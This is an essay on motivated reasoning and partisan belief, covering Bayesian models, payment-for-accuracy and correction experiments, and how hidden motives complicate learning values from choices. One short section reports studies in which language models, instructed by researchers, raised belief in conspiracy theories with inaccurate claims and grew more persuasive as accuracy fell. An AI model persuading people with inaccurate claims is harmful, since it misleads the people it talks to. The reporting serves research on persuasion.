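Kahan also criticizes experiments that only compare people's opinions before and after they read something. He imagines six people who see a study on whether humans are causing climate change. All six think its result is three times as likely if humans are the cause as if they are not.

| | Party | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donny | Democrat | 67% | 86% |
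| Dave | Democrat | 91% | 97% |
| Daphne | Democrat | 33% | 60% |
| Rita | Republican | 1% | 3% |
| Ron | Republican | 9% | 9% |
| Rose | Republican | 67% | 67% |

Ron and Rose had read the study before the experiment and had already taken it into account, so they don't change their views. The gap between the party averages grows from 38 points to 55, although nobody has treated the evidence unfairly.

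### A motive that looks exactly like a prior

Measuring everyone's prior and using only new evidence may not be enough to avoid this trap. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, by the political scientist Andrew Little, proves that, on one natural way of modelling motives, any person with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no such motive who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence.

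Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, gives the steps. A person chooses her beliefs by weighing two things. She pays a penalty for moving away from the probabilities that the evidence supports, and she gains something from believing what she likes. Little measures the penalty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If q is the probability the evidence supports for each possibility, and v is how much she likes believing in it, her best belief is:

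motivated probability = q × e^v, divided by the total of q × e^v over all the possibilities

The division only makes the probabilities add up to one. With two possibilities, such as a ban that works and a ban that doesn't, the motive therefore multiplies the odds by a constant:

motivated odds = motive factor × (prior odds × likelihood ratio)

Multiplication can be done in any order, so this is the same as:

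motivated odds = (motive factor × prior odds) × likelihood ratio

The second line describes an honest person whose prior odds are larger. Suppose a resident has even prior odds that the handgun ban works, a motive factor of 3, and evidence that counts 2 to 1 against the ban. Her odds are 3 × 1 × ½, or 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% probability that the ban works. A neighbour with no motive and prior odds of 3 to 1 also arrives at 60% after seeing the same evidence. Another equally strong piece of evidence against the ban would lower both to 43%, and they will go on agreeing however much evidence they both see.

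Asking about related beliefs, such as trust in the source, doesn't help tell a motive from a prior belief. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), Little discusses a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that the politician abused her office. The reader may have no feelings about the newspaper, but can more easily keep believing in the politician by thinking the newspaper is biased.

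Under the multiplication rule, a motive and a prior belief can produce the same distrust of a source. Suppose a politician is equally likely to be honest or corrupt, and a newspaper is equally likely to be fair or biased. A fair newspaper prints a story of corruption only if it is true, while a biased one prints it whether or not it is true. A neutral reader who sees the story should think there is a 67% chance that the newspaper is biased. A motive factor of 3 in favour of the politician's honesty raises this to 80%. A reader with no motive who began with 3 to 1 odds that the politician was honest would also arrive at 80%. So Ben's distrust of the university might come from a wish about guns, and asking him how much he trusts it would not reveal this.

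If opposed groups respond differently to the same evidence, that doesn't show that their reasoning is motivated, because honest people with different priors might also respond differently. Answers that obey Bayes' rule don't show that people are honest either. In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, a person who moved from 60% to 75%, exactly as the rule required, may still have started at 60% because she liked the claim.

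### What the result assumes

The equivalence depends on how the model penalises inaccuracy. The earlier formula, which included satisfaction from a belief, penalised the squared error. Under it, a resident who disliked the idea that bans work put the probability at 40% when the evidence supported 60%. An honest person with a lower prior could also be at 40%. Now suppose new evidence, six times as likely if bans work as if they don't, raises the supported probability to 90%. The resident moves to 70%, while the honest person moves to 80%. A researcher could tell them apart, but only by knowing how much more likely the evidence was if bans work.

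The motive must also concern what is true, not the belief itself. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, points out that the equivalence between a motive and a prior can fail if people care about features of their own probabilities. For instance, someone who enjoys feeling certain might square her odds, so that 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 and 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. No prior would produce this pattern. Bronnikov thinks motives about what is true are more natural, since a citizen may want to believe that there is peace but is unlikely to want to believe in war with a probability of 0.87.

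Most importantly, the motive has to be a fixed multiplier that does not change the likelihood ratio. Such a motive does limited damage if there is plenty of evidence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that people with different motives would eventually agree. Suppose one resident has a motive factor of 3 and another a factor of ⅓, and both begin with even odds. After ten pieces of evidence that each double the odds, they would be 99.97% and 99.7% confident.

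A value-learning system could therefore predict how a rater would respond to new evidence without determining whether a wish had shaped the rater's prior belief. It would have to determine this before treating the belief as a sign of what the rater values. Choices raise a similar problem.

Kahan describes a different sort of motive, which changes the likelihood ratio itself. Such a motive can produce detectable effects that no unmotivated prior would, and several recent experiments look for them.

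### News above or below a person's own guess

Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses each participant's prior to construct a message that should give her no information about its source. Participants first estimate a number by giving a figure that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message saying either that the truth is higher or that it is lower, and judge whether the message is true.

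Suppose Ana estimates that a handgun ban would prevent 100 shootings a year, and thinks the true number is equally likely to be higher or lower. A source then tells her the number is above 100. There is an even chance that this source always tells the truth or always states the opposite. By Ana's estimate, a truthful source and a lying one were each 50% likely to send that message, so she should still give the source a 50% chance of being truthful. The same holds if the message is "below 100". Her opinion of gun bans can't justify trusting one message more than the other, because her estimate already reflects that opinion.

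Thaler's participants nevertheless tended to trust the messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they preferred. This is hard to explain by a prior or by a motive that acts only as a fixed multiplier. Such a motive would already have shifted Ana's estimate, so she would then treat both messages alike. Thaler's result suggests that the motive acts again when people receive the news. The design also rules out some ordinary errors, such as a general tendency to change one's mind too little, because the correct response is to leave one's trust unchanged.

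The argument depends on people giving their true midpoint. If Ana says 100 because it is a round number but thinks there is a 60% chance the figure is higher, she should give the message "above 100" a 60% chance of being true. Random carelessness of this kind would not bias the results, but if people systematically gave estimates more moderate than their real opinions, the results would look like motivated reasoning. The messages are also artificial. Little and Nunnari point out that most information doesn't tell people whether the truth lies above or below their prior.

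In Bronnikov's model, people's choices about which information to see can reveal a motive. Someone who knows that she bends her beliefs towards what she likes can do so more freely when she is uncertain, so she might turn down precise information even if it were free. A person who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to do that. But people in the model who don't realise that they have a motive never turn down free information. If Kunda is right that motivated reasoning feels like ordinary thinking, many people will be in that position, and their motives won't show in what they choose to read.

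### Rating a study before seeing its result

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, used a more natural task. In four experiments with 4,010 people in total, participants rated the methods of a politically relevant study, some before they knew its result and others afterwards. Withholding the result is a form of blinding, which scientists use to keep people's hopes for a result from affecting their judgement of the work.

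In all four experiments, prior views affected ratings more among people who knew the result than among people with similar views who did not. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, reports that the bias came mostly from marking down unwelcome studies and much less from praising welcome ones. Blinding also affected how credible people later found an unwelcome result and how they changed their beliefs in response to it.

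Celniker concludes that the experiments refute strong versions of the view that partisans evaluate evidence impartially. The blinded ratings provide a good baseline, since nobody can favour a result she hasn't seen. The trouble, as with Coppock's imaginary climate sceptics, is that a result can be an honest reason to change one's opinion of a study. Suppose a resident is 95% sure that handgun bans fail. She reads a description of a study and thinks there is a 90% chance that it is sound. She assumes that a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one gets it half the time. By Bayes' rule, her opinion of the study should then be:

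| | Chance that the study is sound |
|---|---|
| Before she knows the result | 90% |
| The study finds that bans fail | 94% |
| The study finds that bans work | 47% |

She isn't motivated, yet she marks the unwelcome study down by 43 points and the welcome one up by only 4, because she learns much more from a surprising result than from an expected one. So a person with a confident prior would also produce the lopsided pattern that Celniker found.

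This defence works only if participants were judging whether the study was likely to be right. If they were judging the methods as described, the result is mostly irrelevant, because a sample of 200 is the same size whatever the study finds. Celniker asked participants to rate the methods partly for this reason. But participants can still suspect a flaw that the description leaves out, and researchers using an online questionnaire can't prevent that suspicion from affecting the ratings.

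The better evidence for a motive is that people's feelings affected their ratings separately from their expectations. But surveys measure expectations imperfectly, so feelings may seem to matter only because they reflect expectations the questions missed. The experiments show that people's prior views affect their judgement once they know the result, but how much of this effect comes from what they want to be true remains uncertain.

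### Changing the order

Little and Nunnari's test relies on the fact that honest updating doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a voter starts with even odds that a ballot measure is good. Her party's endorsement doubles the odds, and an argument against the measure halves them. She ends at 50% whichever she sees first. Now suppose that knowing about the endorsement makes her dismiss the argument. If the endorsement comes first, she ends at 67%. If the argument comes first, she takes it in before she has a reason to dismiss it, and ends at 50%.

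They ran an experiment of this kind with 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans recruited online. Participants considered six recent state ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each measure, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and others the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, before or after seeing the endorsements.

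The results had several features that other researchers have taken as signs of motivated reasoning. Participants rated arguments that fitted their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. They were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for the measure when their own party endorsed it than when the other party did. A favourable argument raised support by only 5.5 points compared with an unfavourable one. Yet endorsements had no more influence when participants saw them before the arguments. Their estimated effect was 0.8 points smaller in that order, and the margin of error ruled out an increase of much more than 1 point. There was also no clear evidence that participants remembered arguments better when they already knew that the argument suited their party.

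In another experiment with about 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari left out the endorsements. They told participants to write an argument for or against each of three measures and offered a bonus for persuasive writing. Some people learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and the others learned it afterwards. Everyone then wrote their argument and said how likely they would be to vote for the measure.

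| When people learned their side | How much more likely those arguing for the measure were to support it than those arguing against |
|---|---|
| After reading the information | 7.1 points |
| Before reading the information | 11.8 points |

Participants were assigned to sides at random, so the two groups had no reason to start with different priors. The extra 4.7 points has a margin of error of about 2.5. Participants also reported their views after each piece of information, and roughly half of the extra gap seems to have opened while they were reading. This suggests they gave more attention or weight to material they could use. But Little and Nunnari had not planned that analysis in advance, and their planned memory tests showed only small differences that could be due to chance.

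Some of the order effect may not come from how people handled the information. Those who learned their side early moved towards it when they found out, and again when they wrote their argument. The others learned their side and wrote their argument at the same time, which may have moved them less in total. It is also unclear whether people deceived themselves. Little and Nunnari cite work by Zhang and Rand in which rewarding people for paying attention to certain information had a similar effect to giving them a side to argue. If that is right, people who have to make a case may simply notice more of the evidence for it and then follow that evidence.

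The endorsement experiment also has weaknesses. Little and Nunnari chose measures that were not already partisan, so they did not test issues such as abortion, where participants would have known which party supported a measure. The test would miss a motive that acts only as a fixed multiplier, because multiplying by 3, for example, has the same effect at any stage. The test also assumes that people don't reconsider an argument once they learn who supports the measure. But the argument was only three or four sentences long and appeared right next to the endorsements, so reconsidering it would have taken little effort.

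### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because they measured different things. Thaler asked whether a message was true, Celniker and Ditto asked how good a study was, and Little and Nunnari mainly asked how people would vote. The review by Hutmacher and colleagues also suggests that wishes may affect how people judge information more than how they adjust their beliefs. The endorsement experiment fits this fairly well, because participants rated congenial arguments more highly but showed no order effect in their final opinions.

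Measurement can't explain why Little and Nunnari found an order effect in only one of their two experiments, since both asked about voting. They think people become biased when they have to argue. *What Motivates Reasoning?* (Groenendyk and Krupnikov, 2021) reaches a related conclusion. Calling information "political" gave people a motive to argue against it, and opinions moved apart. Without the label, there was no sign of this motive. Reminding people of the value of open-mindedness made them more willing to accept information that went against their views.

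This would also explain why disputes over guns seem much more biased than judgements about an obscure ballot measure. People who hear about gun control may begin preparing a case before they have read anything. But whether people argued was not the only difference between the two experiments by Little and Nunnari. A party endorsement gives people information about a measure as well as a possible motive, while an assigned side gives them only a motive. The arguing experiment also gave people four pieces of information to choose from instead of one.

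Little and Nunnari found only small differences between Democrats and Republicans, and between strong and weak partisans. They suspect that the situation matters more than the person, and that politicians and activists may be more biased than ordinary voters because they argue more, but they didn't test politicians. Comparing two answers from an AI system is closer to evaluating a ballot measure than to defending one, so developers might expect less of this bias from raters, at least if the topic doesn't make them want to argue.

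### What would settle it

According to Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, most scholars now agree that a successful test has to change people's motives experimentally, but nobody has yet done this cleanly. Measuring priors more precisely can't replace such an experiment, since people may hold a prior because they want it to be true.

Little and Nunnari describe an attempt by Lilley and Wheaton to get round the problem by comparing how people respond to information presented as fact and as a hypothetical. An honest person who says how much a study would change her mind should change it by that amount when the study turns out to be real. People changed their minds less in response to real information, particularly when it was unfavourable. But they may have accepted the hypothetical information as true, as people usually do when asked to suppose something, and questioned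 the source only when the information was real.

A better experiment would combine random motives with changes in order. Researchers could ask people about the effect of a handgun ban in a city they know nothing about, and record their priors. They could then promise a payment to each person's favourite charity, with chance deciding whether the charity gets it if the ban worked or if it failed. This gives people a wish without giving them evidence. Some would learn about the payment before seeing several reports of known reliability, and others only afterwards. The three accounts predict different effects of the payment on people's beliefs:

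| | Payment revealed after the reports | Payment revealed before the reports | As the number of reports grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updating | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A motive that multiplies the odds once | Shifts the odds | Shifts the odds equally | The shift stays the same |
| A motive that changes each likelihood ratio | Little or no effect | Shifts the odds | The shift grows |

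If the motive multiplied the odds once by 3, for instance, its effect would be the same after one report as after five. If it instead multiplied each likelihood ratio by 1.5, it would multiply the odds by 1.5 after one report and by about 7.6 after five. Random assignment would also make it possible to detect a fixed motive, which by Little's result can't otherwise be told apart from a prior. The groups would have the same priors on average, so any difference between them would have to come from the payment.

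There is already some evidence that randomly assigned motives can change beliefs. Little mentions studies of mock legal bargaining and debating competitions in which people came to believe more in the side they were randomly assigned, even when researchers paid them for accuracy. These studies make it hard to deny that motives can affect beliefs. They are less informative about Ben, because an assigned role or a payment to charity is a weak substitute for years among friends who distrust gun laws. Researchers can't randomly assign people to such friends, so even a clear experimental result wouldn't show how much of Ben's prior came from what he wanted to be true.

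## What happens when people are paid for accuracy or shown the correct facts

Researchers can pay Ben for correct answers about crime, which strengthens his accuracy goal without changing his values. They can also correct a factual mistake and see whether his view of the handgun ban changes. Both methods test whether his values and beliefs are fused. If two dollars changes his answer, the answer wasn't a fixed belief. If he accepts the correction but opposes the ban as strongly as before, his belief about that fact has changed separately from his opinion of the ban.

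The opposite results are less informative. Suppose Ben's confidence that the ban cuts crime rises from 20% to 80% after a correction, and he starts to support the ban. This could happen if his belief and his opinion were a single attitude, but it would also happen if he had always wanted less crime and had now learned how to get it. Similarly, if someone gives the same answer when paid for accuracy, the answer is probably sincere, but they may still have reached it through motivated reasoning.

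### Paying for correct answers

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under President Reagan. When a national survey asked about it in 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Some of the Democrats may have known the truth and not wanted to give Reagan credit, since surveys rarely reward accuracy. Giving an answer to show loyalty, without believing it, is called expressive responding. It could account for part of gaps like this, which many political scientists took as evidence that partisans can't agree even on basic facts.

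*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias, using two national surveys from 2004 and 2008. Each asked five questions about the economy, such as the unemployment rate, with a time limit to discourage people from looking up the answers. Some people received $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Among unpaid people, 39.6% of answers were errors that made the person's party look good and 28.1% were errors that made it look bad, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced the difference by 5.4 points, to 6.1. The margin of error on that reduction is about 5 points, so payment could have removed anywhere from almost none of the bias to nearly all of it.

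In the 2008 survey, another group was not paid but was told that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. This message reduced the bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as payment, which reduced it to 3.8. Adding President Bush's name to the questions seemed to increase the bias and make both treatments less effective, although these differences could be due to chance.

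In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that paying people for correct answers closed slightly more than half of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In a second experiment they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%. Apparently many partisans realise that they don't know the answer, and give their party's answer because they lose nothing by doing so.

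Later experiments found smaller effects. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, participants judged whether 16 political headlines were true, and some could earn up to a dollar for accuracy. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people accepted more of the true headlines that suited the other side. In the first experiment, the share they accepted rose from 38% to 52%. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. Payment should have stopped people from endorsing headlines they knew to be false, so most of those who endorsed false headlines probably believed them.

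The political scientist Matthew Graham found the smallest effect in an experiment that Dolan (2025) describes in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. Graham asked over 2,800 people to predict economic figures that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction. Those offered money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' predictions was almost as large as it was among those not offered money (0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.44).

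| What people answered questions about | Share of the gap that payment closed | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Political facts, 2008 | Slightly over 50% | Slightly under 50% |
| Economic statistics, 2004 and 2008 | 47% | 53% |
| News headlines, from 2020 | About 30% | About 70% |
| Economic forecasts, 2025 | 14% (could be chance) | 86% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, partly because Bullock and his co-authors left out questions on which the parties already agreed, while Prior and his co-authors kept them.

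A pooled analysis of 44 American studies gives a better idea of the typical effect. Without treatment, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 19% of the length of the answer scale. Payments, appeals and other treatments reduced this gap by a quarter, to about 14%. Payments alone reduced it by about a third. Appeals for honesty or accuracy did much less on average, so their success in 2008 may have been partly luck. However, only three experiments compared payments and appeals directly, and payments did better in just one of them.

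Expressive responding also seems to be rare on at least one divisive question. When researchers tried to get more honest answers about whether the 2020 presidential election was stolen, none of their five initial estimates showed an effect of more than two percentage points among Republicans, and three were in the opposite direction from what expressive responding would predict. Most Republicans who told pollsters that the election was stolen probably believed it.

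### The inauguration photographs

The clearest evidence that people sometimes give answers they know to be false comes from a survey about crowd sizes. In January 2017, President Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults and asked half of them which of the two unlabeled photographs had more people in it. Fifteen percent of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who had not voted.

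The other half had to say which photograph was from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters were wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters. Those errors are harder to interpret, because someone who had never seen the photographs might sincerely guess that the bigger crowd was Trump's. But anyone who looked could see which photograph had more people, so the extra wrong answers to that question among Trump voters are hard to explain except as a show of support.

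In *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the experiment more than two years after the inauguration. Republicans were again more likely to choose the wrong photograph, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the argument about the crowd had faded. PsyPost (2024) notes that the study could not test Democrats in the same way, because the true answer was also the flattering one for them. The results therefore don't show that Republicans are more prone to this than Democrats.

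About 85% of Trump voters gave the correct answer even while the White House insisted on the opposite. The method also works only for claims that nobody could sincerely believe, and few political questions involve such claims. Researchers can also check survey answers against public records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, a sizeable share of Florida Republicans who usually voted by post told a survey that they usually voted in person. Some could have misremembered, but this is less likely for people who had voted by post in every recent election.

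### What payment changes

When payment changes a person's answer, the unpaid answer was not necessarily a lie, because payment can also change how the person reasons. Suppose a Republican is asked about unemployment under a Democratic president. She may know that it is low and say that it is high. Or she may not know, and guess that it is high because she thinks the president is bad. In the second case, if she has money at stake, she may think longer and remember that her sister found a job easily.

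Prior and his co-authors found that payments and appeals reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics, which suggests that many of them had known the right answer. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) disagree, although Sood also worked on the earlier paper. They found that partisan gaps were roughly 40% smaller on questions without features that encourage guessing, and they attribute the difference to guesses that favour a person's own party. In the pooled analysis, the treatments worked no better among people with more education, which gives little support to the idea that knowledgeable people are the main source of expressive responding. The treatments also worked about equally well among strong and weak partisans, which neither explanation would lead us to expect.

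The two explanations have different implications for fusion. If the Republican was lying, her belief was accurate and her loyalty affected only what she said. If she was reasoning carelessly, her loyalty did affect her conclusion, but the effect was weak enough for a dollar or two to remove.

A more serious objection is that payment may lead people to say what they think the researcher believes. Someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can earn $2 by giving the official number. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking explicitly for the official figure, but then they are measuring whether people know that figure, not whether they believe it. People can't look up the answers to Graham's forecasting questions, but someone who expects the government to publish fake figures could still try to predict the fake ones.

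The researchers who ran the headline study addressed this objection with a treatment that involved no money. Participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories harms a person's reputation. They accepted 44% of true but unwelcome headlines, compared with 35% without treatment and 49% with payment. So a wish to earn money by pleasing the fact-checkers can't explain the whole effect. But the text did not clearly reduce partisan bias overall, and participants may still have been trying to please the researchers.

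Some political scientists think unpaid answers are more useful than paid ones because they predict votes better. This makes sense if unpaid answers partly express party loyalty, which also affects votes. But predicting votes better doesn't make unpaid answers a better measure of what people believe.

### Asking what scientists think

Changing the wording of a question can also shrink the gap between groups. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), Kahan gave Americans a test about what climate scientists believe. One statement was that scientists think sea levels would rise if the North Pole's ice cap melted, which is false because the ice is already floating. People on the left and right did about equally well on the test. High scorers on both sides generally knew that scientists blame human activity for global warming, but when asked what they themselves believed,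 high scorers on the left and right disagreed more than low scorers did.

Answers about evolution show a similar pattern. In a 2012 American survey, 48% of people agreed that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. When the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution", 72% agreed.

The simplest explanation is that people have separate beliefs about what scientists think and what is true. Someone who distrusts climate scientists can know exactly what they say and still sincerely think they are wrong, just as an atheist can do well on a test about the Bible.

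Kahan prefers a different explanation. He thinks the question about scientists measures what people know, while their answers about their own belief mostly show which group they belong to. He points to southeast Florida, where residents disagreed about climate change much as other Americans did but widely supported local planning for rising seas. If their answers about climate change reflected the beliefs they used to make decisions, he would expect them to disagree about the planning too.

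The Florida case isn't decisive, because residents can see flooding and want protection from it without having any view on its cause. A better test would pay people for accurate predictions of global temperatures over the next few years. Someone who denies warming only to show group loyalty should predict that temperatures will keep rising, while someone who sincerely doubts the warming should not.

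The two explanations also differ on what would change people's minds. If people have two beliefs, giving them better reasons to trust scientists should bring those beliefs closer together. If the second answer is a badge of loyalty, telling people more about what scientists think will do little, because they already know it. Neither explanation requires the third grade of fusion, in which value and belief are one state, because the first involves two ordinary beliefs and the second involves knowledge and a separate expression of loyalty.

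### Corrections that leave opinions alone

Corrections usually change factual beliefs at least somewhat, as in the work on parallel persuasion, but opinions about policies and politicians often don't change. In two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*) showed people fact-checks of claims Trump made about crime in his convention speech and about jobs in a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about Trump.

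A supporter who learns that Trump was wrong about crime can reasonably keep supporting him, just as an employer can find an error in someone's work without wanting to fire them. Voters support a candidate for many reasons, and they may expect all politicians to exaggerate.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) provide a more direct test in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*. Americans tend to greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the country, which could make them more hostile to immigration. In seven experiments over eleven years, the researchers gave some people the correct figures. Those people lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed. The researchers suggest that people's attitudes may cause the mistaken estimates, rather than the reverse.

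If that is right, the experiments are evidence both for and against fusion. Some people may overestimate immigration because they dislike it, which would be the first grade, in which values influence beliefs. But researchers can correct the estimate without changing the dislike, which suggests that the two are separate.

A small change in belief can also produce a change in opinion too small to detect. Suppose a correction lowers someone's estimate of the number of immigrants by 10 points, and each point accounts for 0.1 points of opposition on a 100-point scale. The correction should reduce opposition by only 1 point, which most experiments would miss. So a single experiment that finds no change in opinion does not rule out that the belief influenced it. Seven experiments with the same result make a large influence unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

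Other corrections have changed opinions. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Gilens told some Americans that crime had fallen for several years in a row, and they became less likely to want more spending on prisons. He told others that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the federal budget, and they became less likely to want it cut. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal gave people five statistics about immigrants' characteristics as well as their number. Attitudes improved, mostly among Republicans and others who had started out more negative, and the improvement was still there a month later.

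Perhaps facts change an opinion only when they bear on the reason for it. Someone who thinks foreign aid takes up a quarter of the budget has a reason to want it cut, and the correct figure removes that reason. Someone who opposes immigration because of crime has no particular reason to change her mind when she learns there are fewer immigrants than she thought. This would explain the results without any fusion of values and beliefs. To check it, researchers would need to ask people for their reasons before correcting them, because reasons given afterwards may be excuses.

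*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports evidence of such excuses from four experiments in different countries. Partisans changed their view of the economy when they saw clear new facts about it, but then credited or blamed the government in whichever way suited their party. For example, people whose party was in power could accept that the economy was doing badly but decide that the government was not responsible. Their values seem to have stopped influencing their beliefs about the economy and started influencing their beliefs about who was responsible for it. A researcher who asked only about the economy would have concluded that the two sides now agreed on the facts.

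### Conversations with AI systems

Unlike a short correction, a conversation can address a person's other reasons as they come up. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's most capable language models at the time. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against each person's theory by addressing the evidence they had given. A comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated.

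The conversations reduced people's belief in their chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. It appeared even among people who said the theory was important to their worldview. About a quarter of the participants who had believed the theory no longer thought it more likely than not, but most still believed it. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such beliefs only express a person's identity and so can't respond to evidence. However, participants reported their own beliefs and weren't paid for accuracy, so some could have given lower ratings because they knew what the researchers wanted.

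Follow-up studies tested why the conversations worked. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions. The conversations still worked after most changes, but not when the model had to persuade people without facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. This made no clear difference, so the content of the arguments seems to matter more than special trust in machines.

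Inaccurate evidence can also change people's beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o. The model increased belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against it. It was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Because these participants started out unsure, they may have had less reason to defend either side than the believers in the 2024 study.

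AI systems can also change opinions about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. This is another exception to the studies in which corrections did not change opinions. A model can offer many claims relevant to an issue, whereas Hopkins and his co-authors corrected only one kind of fact.

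### The three grades of fusion

For the first grade, the payment studies suggest that ordinary surveys exaggerate how much values influence beliefs. Between a quarter and a half of a typical partisan gap may disappear when people have a reason to be accurate. The rest of the gap may still reflect motives, because payment can separate what people say from what they believe but can't show why they believe it.

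Under the second grade, corrections can sometimes provide the data needed to separate values from beliefs. Ben and Cal both put a reward of −0.6 on the handgun ban, Ben because he thought there was only a 20% chance that it would cut crime, and Cal because he prized the freedom to carry a gun despite putting the chance at 80%. Suppose new evidence moves both of them to 50%. If their values stay the same, their choices will differ:

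| | Reward for the ban before | Reward for the ban after | Chance of choosing the ban before | Chance of choosing the ban after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | −0.6 | 0 | 35% | 50% |
| Cal | −0.6 | −1.2 | 35% | 23% |

An observer who knows how their beliefs changed can now tell them apart, but only if the evidence changes nothing else that matters to them. If Cal responds by deciding that the ban would also lead to police abuses, much as the partisans in Bisgaard's study found someone else to blame, his choices will reflect that new belief as well.

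The correction studies are most damaging to the third grade. If a single attitude produced both a person's estimate of the number of immigrants and her opinion of immigration, a correction that changed the estimate should also have changed the opinion. A defender of fusion could say that the attitude is a more general feeling that immigration is bad and never included the estimate, but would then be conceding that the factual belief was separate. The defender would have to concede the same about every other fact that people accept without changing their opinion.

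The inauguration photographs don't support the third grade either, because the Trump voters who picked the emptier one had an accurate belief about the crowds but chose to say something else.

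## Can values be recovered from choices that rest on motivated beliefs?

Nina and Omar are deciding whether to support a handgun ban that would raise their taxes to pay for enforcement. Each supports it if the chance that it cuts crime, multiplied by what a fall in crime is worth to them, is greater than the cost:

support the ban if probability × value > cost

With all amounts in hundreds of dollars a year:

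| | Belief that the ban works | Value of success | Highest cost they accept | Highest cost worth accepting if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 80% | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Omar | 40% | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Both would support the ban at any cost below 4 and oppose it at any cost above 4. A researcher could ask about a thousand bans with different costs and get the same answers from both. Suppose the true chance of success is 10% and the ban costs 0.7. The ban is then worth its cost by Omar's values but not by Nina's. A system acting on their behalf would have to treat them differently, but it couldn't learn how from their choices.

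This problem arises even if both of them formed their beliefs honestly, but motivated reasoning makes it worse because beliefs then follow values. Suppose Nina's neighbour cares half as much about crime (2.5) and gives the ban a 40% chance of working, partly because the neighbour is less eager for it to work. The neighbour would pay up to 1 and Nina up to 4. A learner that assumes they hold the same belief would estimate that Nina cares four times as much, when she cares only twice as much.

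### Probability times value

Bets can reveal what Nina and Omar believe only if a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the ban works. In that case, Nina should be willing to pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the ban works, and Omar only 40 cents. But someone who would need better locks if the ban failed might find a dollar twice as useful in that case. If she gave the ban an even chance of working, she would pay at most 33 cents for the ticket, and the researcher would wrongly infer that she expects the ban to fail. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a thing depends on the state of the world.

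In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) describes an expert who expects a candidate to win an election but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter to her. She therefore won't pay anything for a bet that he wins, and a stranger who relied on her bets would conclude that she expects him to lose.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, state the general result. Let p(s) be the probability a person gives to state s, and v(x, s) the value of outcome x in that state. Choices fix only the product:

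w(x, s) = p(s) × v(x, s)

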